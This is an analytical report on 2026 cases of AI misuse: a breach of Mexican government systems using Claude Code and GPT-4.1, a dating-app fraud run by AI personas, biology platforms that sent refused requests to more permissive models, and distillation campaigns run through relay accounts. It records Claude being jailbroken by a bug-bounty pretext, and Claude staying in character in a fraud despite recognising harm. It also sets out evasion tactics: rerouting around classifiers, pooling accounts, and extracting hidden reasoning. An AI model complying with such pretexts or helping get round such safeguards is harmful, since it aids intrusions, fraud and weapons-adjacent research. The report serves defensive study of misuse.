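| Tamaulipas state government | The system that manages staff logins |
| Mexico City health department | An email server |

The attacker also built a program that drew taxpayers' details from the tax authority's live systems, and forged tax certificates that contained real data.

Mexico has about 130 million people, so the 195 million taxpayer records presumably include companies, people who have died, or duplicates. The civil registry figure is less certain, because Live Science quotes the same technical report as listing 295 civil records.

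Two of the organisations disputed the February account. The electoral institute said it had found no breach in recent months, and Jalisco said only federal networks had been affected. Gambit's later findings are hard to reconcile with Jalisco's denial, since they include 37 of the state's database servers and hidden software planted across 20 of its agencies.

### What Claude did and what it refused

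Claude Code did most of the hands-on work, generating about 75% of the commands that ran on remote systems. The attacker sent it 1,088 prompts over 34 sessions, which led to 5,317 commands, or about five per prompt.

Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions* and SOCRadar describe a lone attacker, while Live Science refers to a small group. Cybersecurity Dive reports that, according to Gambit, manual methods were enough to break into several of the victims, so some of the break-ins would probably still have happened even if both providers had refused every request from the start.

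The attacker told Claude that the work was for a bug bounty, a scheme in which an organisation pays outsiders to report security flaws. When the instructions included deleting logs, Claude objected that a genuine bug hunter needs to document what they do. The attacker then stopped arguing, presented the work differently and got past the safeguards. At the tax authority, the attacker's commands were running on a government server about 40 minutes after Claude's first refusal.

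Claude continued to refuse some requests after that. Eyal Sela, Gambit's director of threat intelligence, wrote that throughout the campaign Claude questioned whether operations were legitimate, asked for proof of authorisation and declined to write certain tools. An Anthropic representative said that the attacker had kept probing until a jailbreak worked and that Claude still occasionally refused afterwards. Each refusal blocked only a single request, so the attacker could try again. Counting refusals across all 34 sessions might have identified the account as dangerous, even though each request came with an innocent explanation.

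*AI in the Breach*, by Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, examines the intrusion at Monterrey's water utility in more detail. Dragos analysed more than 350 files, most of them AI-written scripts. The attacker had not previously shown interest in industrial equipment. While surveying the office network, Claude identified one server as a gateway to the systems that monitor and control the water supply, and looked for a way in.

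An automated attempt to guess the server's password failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems. The model's safeguards had failed, but according to SOCRadar, the utility resisted the attacker's wider efforts because it maintained its systems better, updated software promptly and handled passwords carefully.

### The dispute over OpenAI's model

Gambit and OpenAI disagree about whether OpenAI's model helped. According to Gambit, the attacker used a 17,550-line program to collect data from 305 of the tax authority's servers and send it to GPT-4.1 through the API. The model returned 2,597 structured reports, which the attacker gave to Claude. OpenAI banned the accounts and said in February that it had identified attempts by the attacker to violate its usage policies and that its tools had refused to comply.

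Early coverage was unclear about which model had produced the reports. Claims Journal quoted Curtis Simpson, Gambit's chief strategy officer, as saying that "it" had produced thousands of detailed reports with plans ready to carry out. Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems* took "it" to mean ChatGPT, and Gambit's later count of the GPT-4.1 reports supports that reading. Dragos also concluded that OpenAI's models had processed the collected data and written structured output in Spanish, but Dragos was assisting Gambit's investigation, so its conclusion was not fully independent.

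Both companies may be describing part of what happened. OpenAI's safeguards may have refused every question they recognised as part of an attack, such as how to move through a ministry's network, but let through requests that looked like routine maintenance, such as summarising a server's settings. OpenAI's statement covered the attempts it had identified, and came more than six weeks before Gambit published its full report. Gambit's version deserves more weight because it counts 2,597 reports written by the model, which could not have written them if it had refused every request.

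### Fallback or division of labour

An attacker may use two models to get around a refusal or simply to divide the work. In a fallback after a refusal, the second model does what the first one refused. When the work is divided, each model does a different task and neither needs to have refused anything, as when the garden tool maker uses one company's model to translate its manuals and another's to draw the diagrams.

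Most of the evidence suggests that the Mexican attacker divided the work between Claude and GPT-4.1, rather than turning to OpenAI when Claude refused a request. After the best-documented refusal, at the tax authority, the attacker kept working on Claude and succeeded within the hour. GPT-4.1 mainly turned server data into reports, whereas the refusals that Sela described concerned hacking operations and tools. The attacker also had a large program for producing these reports and passed the results back to Claude, which looks more like a planned workflow than a quick way around a refusal.

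Some of the attacker's questions to ChatGPT fit fallback better. Claims Journal reported that the attacker turned to ChatGPT when Claude "encountered problems" or needed more information, and asked it how to move through networks and how likely the operation was to be detected. Claude was doing similar work. But the problem could have been a broken script rather than a refusal, and OpenAI said its own tools refused as well. Comparing the times of Claude's refusals with those of the ChatGPT prompts would help settle whether refusals prompted the switch, but the records are split between Anthropic and OpenAI.

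The distinction affects what a provider can achieve alone. If an attacker uses a second provider as a fallback, a refusal by the first stops the task only if the second also refuses. If the attacker uses each provider for a different part of the work, there may be no refusal for the second provider to learn about, but a ban removes one part of the operation until the attacker replaces it.

An attacker who divides work between providers can fall back on one when another bans them, though some tasks are easier to move than others. If OpenAI had banned the attacker in the Mexican government breach early, Claude could probably have summarised the server data instead. Losing Claude would have been more disruptive, since it generated most of the remote commands, but the attacker could have tried to move that work to GPT-4.1.

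### Dating apps and firewalls

GTG-15001, a China-based app studio, is a clearer case of dividing work among models. The studio ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas talking with at least 25,000 people. Claude ran the personas and sent about 2.36 million messages, or roughly two per second.

The studio used other companies' models for separate tasks. A small model suggested replies for real people the studio paid to use the apps, scored the attractiveness of faces, and moderated photos and voices. An image-editing model made pictures for the profiles. The paid workers handled live video calls and followed users on social media, which made the apps seem authentic. Users saw about three AI personas for every real person, and they had to buy more messages once they used up their quota.

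The studio did not need a fallback, because Claude stayed in character in nearly all the conversations that Anthropic sampled. The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion service. In a few cases, including some where users disclosed a serious illness, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. The fraud depended on how the studio advertised the apps and charged for messages, and neither was visible in any single conversation.

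Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with the other AI companies involved. If Anthropic had acted alone, the studio would still have had its image model and the small model that suggested replies. The studio could have tried running the personas on the small model too, though the conversations would probably have been less convincing.

Much less is known about how AI was used in a campaign against Fortinet's FortiGate firewalls. Amazon's researchers reported in February 2026 that a small group had used widely available AI tools to help break into more than 600 of the devices across dozens of countries, according to Claims Journal. That description could fit a group that switched providers after being blocked, one that used different providers for different tasks, or one whose members preferred different chatbots. The number of devices is not evidence for any of these explanations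 over the others, because a single model can write a script that attacks hundreds of machines.

### What one provider could see

In the Mexican case, the attacker sent Anthropic's service hacking requests and reports that GPT-4.1 had produced. The service may also have processed the code that sent data to OpenAI. Dragos found that Claude had written the attacker's central program, which was about 17,000 lines long. Gambit gave a similar length for the program that called GPT-4.1, so the two may well be the same.

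The attacker sent OpenAI's service data from hundreds of servers, including passwords and access keys, and asked it to analyse the data. These requests would alarm anyone who knew the servers had been hacked, but a contractor auditing a government's old computers might send similar ones. Neither provider could see the attacker's account at the other, or the break-ins the attacker carried out by hand.

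Gambit could connect the two because the attacker had carelessly left evidence publicly accessible. Its researchers found this evidence, which included long conversations with Claude, while testing new ways to look for attacks. Dragos dates the recovery of this material to late February, after the last known activity. Anthropic said it had investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts, which suggests that the bans followed Gambit's discovery and so came too late to prevent the thefts.

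Unit 42 investigated intrusions in April 2026 at a Mexican transport organisation, part of a campaign that also affected federal ministries and water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador. These attackers also exposed their own activity, by leaving a chat interface for several models open to the internet on their server, along with their prompt history. Such an interface can store the prompts sent to every model, while each commercial provider receives only the prompts sent to its own.

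Unit 42 links this campaign to the pattern in Gambit's report but does not establish that the same person was responsible. If the same person was behind both, the February bans displaced the activity instead of ending it. Otherwise, the later attacks are not evidence of whether those bans worked.

A provider can also learn about a user's activity elsewhere from what they ask its model to write. OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement, who had asked for help planning a covert influence campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user also had it edit regular status reports on what they called "cyber special operations". These reports revealed a well-funded effort against critics and opponents at home and abroad. If the user had edited the reports with another company's model, OpenAI might have seen little more than the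 request that ChatGPT refused.

Anthropic found a similar clue when it investigated a China-based actor who was using Claude to build military targeting software. The actor had connected the software to another model on an internal network. Anthropic could learn of that connection from the actor's use of Claude, but it could not monitor or shut off the other model.

An attacker can also divide work among several copies of one provider's model. A group in northern Yemen that was developing guided weapons used separate copies of Claude to write code, do research and review the code. The group also spread the work over many sessions so that none showed its full purpose. Anthropic could still compare the sessions because they all ran on its service. If the group had used a different company's model for each job, each company would have seen only its own part, and the research alone might have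 looked harmless.

Providers can fill some of these gaps by contacting each other directly, with or without a formal sharing arrangement. OpenAI told Anthropic about an offender who had returned to OpenAI's platform, and the tip led Anthropic to an account producing political posts about Kenya. The user supplied the arguments and hashtags and had Claude turn them into batches of exactly 50 posts, written to look like the views of ordinary people. Anthropic removed the account and the organisation behind it, then built detectors for the same pattern.

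The posts do not seem to have reached real people outside the network of fake accounts and local influencers, so removing the user's account probably prevented little immediate harm. But the tip let Anthropic act on an operation it might otherwise have missed. Anthropic's report does not show whether the user came to Claude after losing access at OpenAI, which would be displacement, or had been using both services all along. To find out, the two companies would have to compare when the accounts were opened and banned.

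## A research platform that sent refused requests to another model

In a biological research case from May 2026, a developer built software that switched to a second provider after a refusal, and later had Claude write much of the code. Anthropic described it as the first of five biological cases in its September 2026 misuse report. It is the clearest public example of an automatic fallback after a safety refusal. In the Mexican breach and the Kenyan influence campaign, outsiders can only guess whether a refusal or a ban sent anyone to a second provider. But this is one company's account, and outsiders cannot check most of it because Anthropic did not name the platform, the scientists, their institutions or their countries.

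### From a grant application to a platform

In May, Anthropic's biological safety classifier blocked a request for help writing a grant application for gain-of-function research on a mosquito-borne virus. Such research alters an organism to give it a new or stronger property. It can help scientists develop vaccines and treatments, but it can also make a pathogen more dangerous. The applicants appeared to be civilian researchers, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute.

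The classifier blocked every exchange connected with the application, but Anthropic's investigators kept going because the combination of the subject and the institute worried them. They found that the request would normally have passed through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to language models. Many of these scientists were virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions, in countries where Anthropic does not offer its services. The platform routed their traffic through computers in the United States to get around the regional exclusion, and it used a service with zero data retention, so the content could not be reviewed later.

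The developer also used Claude to help build the platform, through grey-market resellers and accounts with invented identities. These accounts did not have zero data retention. Anthropic doesn't explain how it learned so much about the platform's design, but the most likely source is the developer's own sessions. If so, the developer's work on the platform was less well hidden than its customers' work.

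The developer said that customers in academic research were sensitive to Claude's refusals. To give them a smoother service, the developer had built a fallback that sent sensitive requests to a competitor's model when Claude refused them.

Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that Anthropic did not say which model received the rerouted request or whether that model answered. The refusal may have delayed the scientists by only a few seconds if the second model answered, but if it also refused, two companies had independently stopped the same request. The developer's later work suggests that the other models were useful to the platform's customers, since there is little reason to build and test a route to a model that also refuses. This evidence is indirect, however, and doesn't show how good any answers were.

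### Rerouting before a refusal

When the investigation ended in May, Anthropic banned all the associated accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay networks used to evade its regional blocks. It also shared its findings with the affected AI companies and government authorities. The operator regained access within days and, within weeks, was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions registered to new identities. The scientists kept accessing Claude through partner companies that offered zero data retention.

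The software originally sent each request to Claude first and turned to another model only if Claude would not answer. The developer then changed it to send biology prompts straight to more permissive models. Before releasing the new version, the developer tested it with prompts that Claude normally rejects. The test was set to fail if the prompts reached Claude.

Suppose the platform handles 1,000 prompts a day, of which 40 concern sensitive virology, and Claude's classifier catches 90% of those 40. Under the original design, Anthropic records 36 refusals a day from one customer, which is a good reason to investigate. The platform sends those 36 prompts to the other model, and Claude answers the four that the classifier missed.

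Now suppose the new software sends the other model 60 prompts a day instead of 36. These are 38 of the 40 sensitive prompts and 22 harmless ones that look similar. Only two sensitive prompts reach Claude, and the classifier probably blocks both. The refusals in Anthropic's records fall from 36 a day to about two, much as they would if the scientists had mostly stopped asking sensitive questions.

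Claude now answers almost none of the sensitive prompts, down from four a day, which is an improvement if a provider judges its safeguards only by its own model's answers. But the provider with the stricter classifier has lost its best evidence to the provider of the more permissive model. Whether anyone acts on that evidence now depends on the second provider, which may not be looking for it. Gounder notes that no US law required Anthropic to build its classifier.

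### How each safeguard performed

The request block worked on the grant application. It also gave Anthropic the lead that exposed the platform, which may have mattered more than withholding the text. After the bans, Claude helped edit write-ups of the same research, which described the work in milder terms. Anthropic inferred from these documents that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal. Common Dreams, a news site, relayed Anthropic's statement that it had blocked all the researchers' attempts, which is true of the grant application but not of everything that followed.

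Regional exclusion did not keep the scientists out. The platform handled the disguise for all of them, so one developer's work gave access to dozens of people who might not have gained it on their own. The rule still helped Anthropic act in two other biological cases, both involving research on toxins. Anthropic banned those accounts for using Claude from unsupported regions, without first having to decide whether the science was dangerous, which experts might have debated for months.

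The account bans interrupted the developer's work for a few days, but there is no sign that they interrupted the scientists' access for long. The scientists did not depend on the developer's own accounts, so closing those could not cut them off. Anthropic recognised the operator again, since it described what the new accounts were doing, but it does not say how quickly. Bans are much more effective if the company spots a returning customer within a day than if it takes two months. In September, Anthropic described its bans against this group in the present tense, as ongoing.

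Zero data retention weakened the other safeguards but did not disable them. A refusal could still trigger an alert, but investigators could not review the ordinary traffic around it, which might have shown what the other scientists on the platform were working on.

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule would not have closed this gap, because eligible customers can keep using earlier models with zero data retention, as Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains. According to Anthropic, all five biological cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which the rule does not cover. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards would work poorly in this kind of case, because its alerts go to the customer. If the customer were a platform like this one, the developer would learn from each alert which prompts to divert next.

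Warning other companies was the only measure that could affect the diverted requests, because Anthropic could not see or block them and the company receiving them could. A warning would also have been more useful after the redesign, when the other provider was receiving the platform's most sensitive work in one stream. No company has said publicly that it received such a warning or closed an account because of one. The platform later used "more permissive" models, in the plural, which could equally mean that the first competitor had tightened its rules or that the developer had added more options.

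### The over-refusal explanation

The developer described the rerouting code to Claude as a fix for over-refusal, the blocking of harmless requests, and Claude wrote much of it. Writing software that chooses between models is an ordinary programming task that a biology classifier is unlikely to flag, and gateway makers openly sell products that do the same thing.

Anthropic acknowledges that over-refusal in biology is also a problem. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. An update in August reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's testing, mainly helping patients, students and doctors rather than virologists.

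However, this is a poor explanation for the platform. Its developer had built the first fallback by May, before Fable 5 came out, and Anthropic found no use of Fable in the biological cases. The developer also tested the fallback by checking that prompts that broke Anthropic's rules went to another model, whereas someone trying to fix over-refusal would test it with harmless questions that Claude wrongly rejects. But it was Anthropic that judged the prompts to break its rules, and a virologist whose daily work falls under those rules may sincerely regard every refusal as a mistake.

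Anthropic's own fallback also sends a refused biology question to another model, but the company picks one that can give a malicious user less help, while the platform's developer picked models that refused less.

### What the scientists intended

Anthropic describes the people in all five cases as working scientists and does not assert that they intended harm. It withheld their names because identifying them could expose them to harm. Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, on the grant application: "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised." Klein added that gain-of-function research at a military institution was still concerning.

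Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who saw the report before publication, told Volz that it contained "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models, but the published evidence does not support such a definite description. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that it was impossible to determine how the research related to any weapons programme, if it did at all. The pathogens in the report already circulate and threaten public health, so scientists have good reasons to study them. The US military also funds infectious disease research to protect its troops.

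The hidden identities are harder to interpret. Koblentz acknowledged that secrecy can be a sign of a weapons programme, but said it could also mean that scientists wanted the best tools for their research and careers. An ordinary virologist in an excluded country would have to hide their identity just as a weapons scientist would, because Anthropic refuses service to both. Evasion is therefore weaker evidence of intent here than it would be if honest users could get access lawfully.

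Koblentz would judge the question by looking at a scientist's publications, the institution's affiliations, its funding, and other evidence that the country has an active weapons programme. Outsiders cannot do any of this without names. Anthropic's decision to withhold them is fair to people who may be innocent, but it leaves the public unable to resolve the uncertainty that led to that decision.

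### A bird flu researcher on older models

Anthropic's safeguards worked better in the second case in its report. A researcher in a region where Claude is not supported was planning work on how avian influenza adapts to mammals. Such work could help scientists recognise a dangerous natural strain early, but it could also help someone create a dangerous strain or lead to a laboratory accident. The researcher reached Claude through a rented server in the United States, using an email address with an automatically generated username from a privacy-focused service.

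Over several weeks, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude. All of them went to Sonnet 4 and, after Anthropic withdrew it, Haiku 4.5, both in Anthropic's weakest class of models. Anthropic attributes this to the classifiers on its stronger models, which block high-risk work of this kind. These older models had lighter safeguards because Anthropic's tests had found that even the more capable models of 2025 could not meaningfully help an expert do dangerous biology.

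Anthropic estimates that the uplift was limited and "primarily clerical". "Clerical" seems to understate some of the help it lists, which included planning studies and prioritizing experiments. Its more convincing argument is that neither model could do biology at an expert's level, so a research plan from either might not improve on what the researcher already had in mind.

But the estimate is Anthropic's own, and outside checks in this area are scarce. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* criticises Anthropic for disclosing no independent assessment of that later model's chemical and biological risks, although outsiders had examined other risks. Anthropic also does not report how often the bird flu researcher tried a stronger model and failed, so price or habit might explain part of the researcher's choice of model.

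In both cases, a strict classifier blocked scientists' requests and they used another model instead. The results differed because Anthropic controlled the alternatives in only one case. A researcher who stays with Claude can fall back only on models that Anthropic keeps available, and Anthropic can ensure that the lightly guarded ones are weak. The platform's developer could choose any model on the market, including any that was both capable and permissive.

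This kind of confinement lasts only while the user stays with the provider, and Anthropic would not know if the bird flu researcher had also been asking another company's model for help. It also depends on the least guarded model remaining weak at biology. Providers replace old models with better ones, so the weakest model available gradually improves and will eventually need the stricter safeguards too.

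### Why Anthropic wants more than classifiers

Anthropic concluded from the five cases that its classifiers work well on the subjects they are meant to restrict, but that a growing range of valuable biology falls outside those subjects. In the third case, a relay's customer had Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on another group of viruses in about an hour. The classifiers did not block it, because the work had a plausible beneficial purpose. The two toxin projects also went ahead largely without refusals. Anthropic had designed the classifier to stop novices from making known weapons, rather than professionals from studying new compounds that might become medicines.

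A stricter classifier would not solve this, because the text of a request often does not reveal its purpose. Anthropic therefore argues that safe access will require "account and institutional signals" to verify who the user is, along with enough data retention to notice misuse.

Account signals include how someone opened an account and where they connect from. In the third case, Anthropic found that logins to the relay came through proxies (intermediary servers) that a banned group of accounts had also used. Institutional signals concern the user's employer, funder and partners. The first case supports using them, because the classifier detected only a forbidden subject. The mention of a military institute helped persuade Anthropic's staff to investigate, which led them to the platform.

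These signals produce false alarms too. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls "adversarial state institutions", it found roughly 35 research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, so a rule based on the institution alone would have flagged mostly harmless work. The signals are most useful in combination, when a project involves a sensitive subject, a worrying institution and a disguised connection.

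They are also easy to hide. The platform's customers reached Claude through other people's accounts, and the institute came to light only because a grant application has to describe where the work will take place. In one of the toxin cases, the researcher told Claude to keep descriptions of the substances vague in progress reports. In response, Anthropic uses trusted access programmes to make scientists identify themselves before they get the most capable help.

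Anthropic uses Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, to illustrate a limit of identity checks. Most of the programme's thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work, so a provider could have verified every one of them and asked about the purpose of their research without learning that it was for weapons.

Anthropic says that other companies have taken similar steps with their most capable biology models. Those steps matter especially for a platform like this one, because it can send refused requests to another model and needs to find only one capable model with looser safeguards.

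## Distillation campaigns and the resale of access

The developer of the biology platform bought some of its access to Claude from grey-market resellers. Such relays also have much larger customers. During 2026, Anthropic accused seven Chinese AI companies of collecting Claude's answers, mostly through relays and fraudulent accounts, to train their own models.

### Training one model on another's answers

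Distillation trains one model, the "student", to imitate the answers of another, usually larger model, the "teacher". The maker of garden tools might want a small translation model that costs little to run on its own server. It could send 50,000 paragraphs to a large model, save the translations, and train the small model on them until it produces similar ones. The student learns from the answers alone, so its developer doesn't need a copy of the teacher.

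AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic calls distillation illicit when it is an "industrial-scale, covert campaign" to copy a model's capabilities without authorisation. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the campaigns it found broke its terms of service and its regional rules, which bar it from selling Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Illicit distillation uses the same training method as the routine kind, but Anthropic objects to the lack of permission and the fraud that hides it.

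A model trained on another model's answers learns very little from any one of them. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes attackers querying a model millions of times to build a training set. They also want the model's reasoning, because the new model learns more from a worked solution than from a final answer. Anthropic shows customers only a summary of Claude's reasoning, partly to make copied transcripts less useful. One company tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting the full reasoning. Most failed, but the company used the successful techniques in a larger campaign.

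A customer who sent millions of such requests from one account would hit its rate limit and attract attention. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Any business might send it, but the purpose is much clearer when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

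Spreading the work over more accounts makes each one look ordinary. At its peak, the campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts. That is about 860 per account, or one every 100 seconds around the clock, a rate that a single busy coding agent could produce. A relay network used by Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, was even harder to notice because it spread almost 300,000 requests over ten days and 5,380 accounts, fewer than six a day per account.

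### What a relay sells

Relay operators need a steady supply of accounts. They open thousands with false identities and fake or stolen payment cards, and add API keys stolen from legitimate customers. In March 2026, criminals planted credential-stealing code in several software projects, including the gateway LiteLLM. Google Threat Intelligence Group warned that the compromise could expose many AI API keys.

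The buyers cannot, or would rather not, open accounts themselves. They include people in countries the provider doesn't serve, the studio behind the fake dating apps, and AI companies. A relay sends all their requests through the same accounts. Anthropic found one relay that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. In the biology case where Opus 5 drafted a grant application, the account belonged to a relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days.

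Mixing customers on one account makes each customer's pattern of use harder to detect. The distiller's repetitive prompts are scattered among homework and programming questions, and a virologist's prompts among the distiller's. A provider that judges the account as a whole sees the combined activity of a dozen people, which doesn't resemble that of any single user. Banning the account cuts them all off, though probably not for long, because the relay can move them to another.

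Hackers also pool accounts. Google reported in May 2026 that a China-linked group, which had targeted governments mainly in South and Southeast Asia, used software that combined accounts at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The software lets users share costs and keep working when one account closes. Google also reported that another China-linked group had tried to automate opening premium accounts and cancelling them immediately. Google did not accuse either group of distillation, but its findings are relevant because they come from a different provider and describe much the same infrastructure. Google advises providers to look for signs of the pooling software in network data, which could expose the whole pool rather than one account.

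A relay can sell its customers' conversations as well as access. The conversations pass through its servers, and Anthropic says operators often save them without users' knowledge or consent. SenseTime, one of the seven companies, allegedly trained on conversations with Claude that it had bought from data vendors. SenseTime also used Claude directly to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs, but banning the accounts behind that work would not have cut off the purchased conversations. Closing a relay would stop its supply of new transcripts but would not recover any already sold.

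MiniMax, another of the seven, allegedly set up its own relay through a shell company with no visible link to its parent. The service sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but to no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's. Anthropic infers that MiniMax built it to collect conversations for training. That is plausible, but MiniMax might also have left out its own models to hide its ownership of an ordinary reselling business.

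### Customers who got a different model

People who use an AI service through an intermediary usually cannot tell which model answered, because they see only the text. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot forwarded some Kimi customers' requests to Claude and displayed Claude's answers as Kimi's. DeepSeek allegedly did the same to selected customers using other companies' coding tools. These customers may have received better answers than they paid for, but a dishonest relay could do the reverse and charge for Claude while supplying a cheaper model.

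The more serious harm was to confidentiality. An engineer building a system for a large Chinese state-owned company entered internal code and working credentials from several Chinese firms into what looked like Kimi, and Moonshot passed them to Anthropic. Another Kimi user, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance records about one person. Requests that DeepSeek relayed contained working credentials for a Russian government database. Anthropic says it doesn't know whether Moonshot told its customers that it was passing on their requests, and thinks DeepSeek's customers probably didn't know.

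Xiaomi, by contrast, allegedly saved its customers' conversations with its own MiMo models and later replayed them to Claude to produce training data. Anthropic found no sign that Xiaomi answered its customers with Claude. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered and then extended a free trial of one model to attract developers whose work it could use this way. The only evidence for that motive is that most of the copying began as the trial was ending, and companies offer free trials for many reasons.

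Many of the conversations Xiaomi replayed had reached it through model-routing services popular in the United States and Europe. They contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of users in at least a dozen languages. Users who chose a MiMo model through one of these services had decided to trust the service and Xiaomi, but they had not agreed to have their text sent through a relay's fraudulent accounts to a third company, which then examined it during an investigation.

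### The figures for each company

Anthropic's first disclosure, on February 23, 2026, covered three companies and more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The totals in its September report are much larger, but they cover periods of very different lengths.

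| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts that Anthropic counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two main pools |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one relay network over ten days |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 over ten days |
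| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

Dividing the totals by the number of days changes the ranking. Alibaba averaged about 1.6 million exchanges a day and DeepSeek about 860,000, so DeepSeek's daily rate was more than half of Alibaba's, although its total was only a twelfth as large. Moonshot averaged about 250,000 a day. The customer requests it forwarded were probably a small part of that, at roughly 30,000 a day during the ten days Anthropic described. Anthropic gave no totals for SenseTime or MiniMax in September.

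Exposure and enforcement in February do not seem to have discouraged Moonshot or DeepSeek, whose later totals are far above their earlier ones. Better detection could explain some of the increase, but probably not all of it for DeepSeek, which went from 150,000 exchanges in an entire campaign to more than five times that many on an average day.

### The companies' responses and the evidence

Anthropic made all these attributions and says it has high confidence in them. In February it listed its evidence: matching network addresses, the technical data attached to requests, shared infrastructure, and in some cases confirmation from other companies that had seen the same actors. It traced some DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also compared MiniMax's activity with the company's product plans. When Anthropic released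 a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

The accused companies have said little. Moonshot declined to comment on the September allegations, and DeepSeek did not reply to a request sent outside office hours, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026). Alibaba had not answered a similar request from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, about an accusation in June.

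The US government made the same charge on September 8, two days before Anthropic's report, when the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu in a joint advisory. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the activity, and that a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded. The four companies did not immediately respond. The advisory adds some weight to Anthropic's claims, but less than fully independent evidence would, because the agencies probably relied on American AI companies for at least some of their records of API traffic.

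Researchers were more sceptical of some earlier claims. In July, US officials accused Moonshot of copying an American model to make Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers pointed to the lack of evidence. Anthropic's September account is far more specific about what Moonshot did, but we cannot tell from records of Moonshot's requests how much of Kimi's ability came from Claude. CyberScoop quotes the US agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy, a much stronger claim than the traffic figures can support.

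Chinese regulators apparently took part of Anthropic's report seriously. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*, citing people with knowledge of the matter, reports that China's internet regulator is investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot sent sensitive user data to Claude. Stan's *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (2026) adds that the regulator summoned all seven companies and questioned staff at DeepSeek and Moonshot, neither of which had commented publicly by September 22. The investigation concerns leaked data rather than distillation, and it does not show that the companies forwarded user data. But it suggests that the regulator did not think the forwarding was obviously invented.

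### Alibaba's second pool of accounts

Alibaba's campaign is the clearest example of misuse moving from banned accounts to others at the same provider. Alibaba first used a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts with disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and connections that appeared to come from private homes. After Anthropic banned the pool, Alibaba "quickly shifted" its traffic to a second one. Some accounts in the second pool had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so three competitors were apparently using the same relay network.

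Based on Anthropic's own numbers, the campaign appears to have been growing at the time. In June, the company told US senators that people linked to Alibaba had run about 28.8 million exchanges through roughly 25,000 fake accounts. *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026) gives the period as April 22 to June 5, which overlaps with the period covered by the September total, so the two figures should not be added. Even if all 28.8 million exchanges took place in May and early June, at least 122 million of the September total must have come in the eight weeks after June 5. The average would have risen from about 640,000 exchanges a day to about 2.2 million.

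The comparison is valid only if Anthropic counted the same way both times, and it may have recognised more of Alibaba's accounts by September. In that case the June figure missed most of the campaign, which would also be a reason to doubt that account bans work well.

An early ban costs the distiller more than a late one. Suppose a relay pays $20 to set up an account that sends 860 requests a day. If the provider takes ten days to ban it, the set-up cost is about a quarter of a cent per request. If the provider bans it within an hour, the account has sent only about 36 requests, and the set-up cost is about 56 cents per request, more than 200 times as much. Banning thousands of accounts at once achieves much less if they have already delivered most of what the customer wanted.

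Reducing the traffic may not be enough either. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from distillation with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. If bans had cut Alibaba's total in half, it would still have had some 75 million exchanges to train on. In a break-in, by contrast, losing access halfway through can leave the attacker with nothing.

### Why Zhipu gave up on Fable

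Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai, moved for a different reason. Before releasing GLM 5.3, the company was trying to improve its models' hacking skills. Its researchers turned public records of software weaknesses into practice problems and wanted a leading American model to solve them so that GLM could learn from the solutions.

Zhipu's employees first tried Claude Fable, but its stricter safeguards spoiled enough of the results that Zhipu eventually gave up on it. They then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and the top model of another US company, which Anthropic did not name. According to Anthropic, they switched "expressly because they assessed the safeguards were weaker". The other company's model mainly supplied the solutions, while Opus 4.6 graded them.

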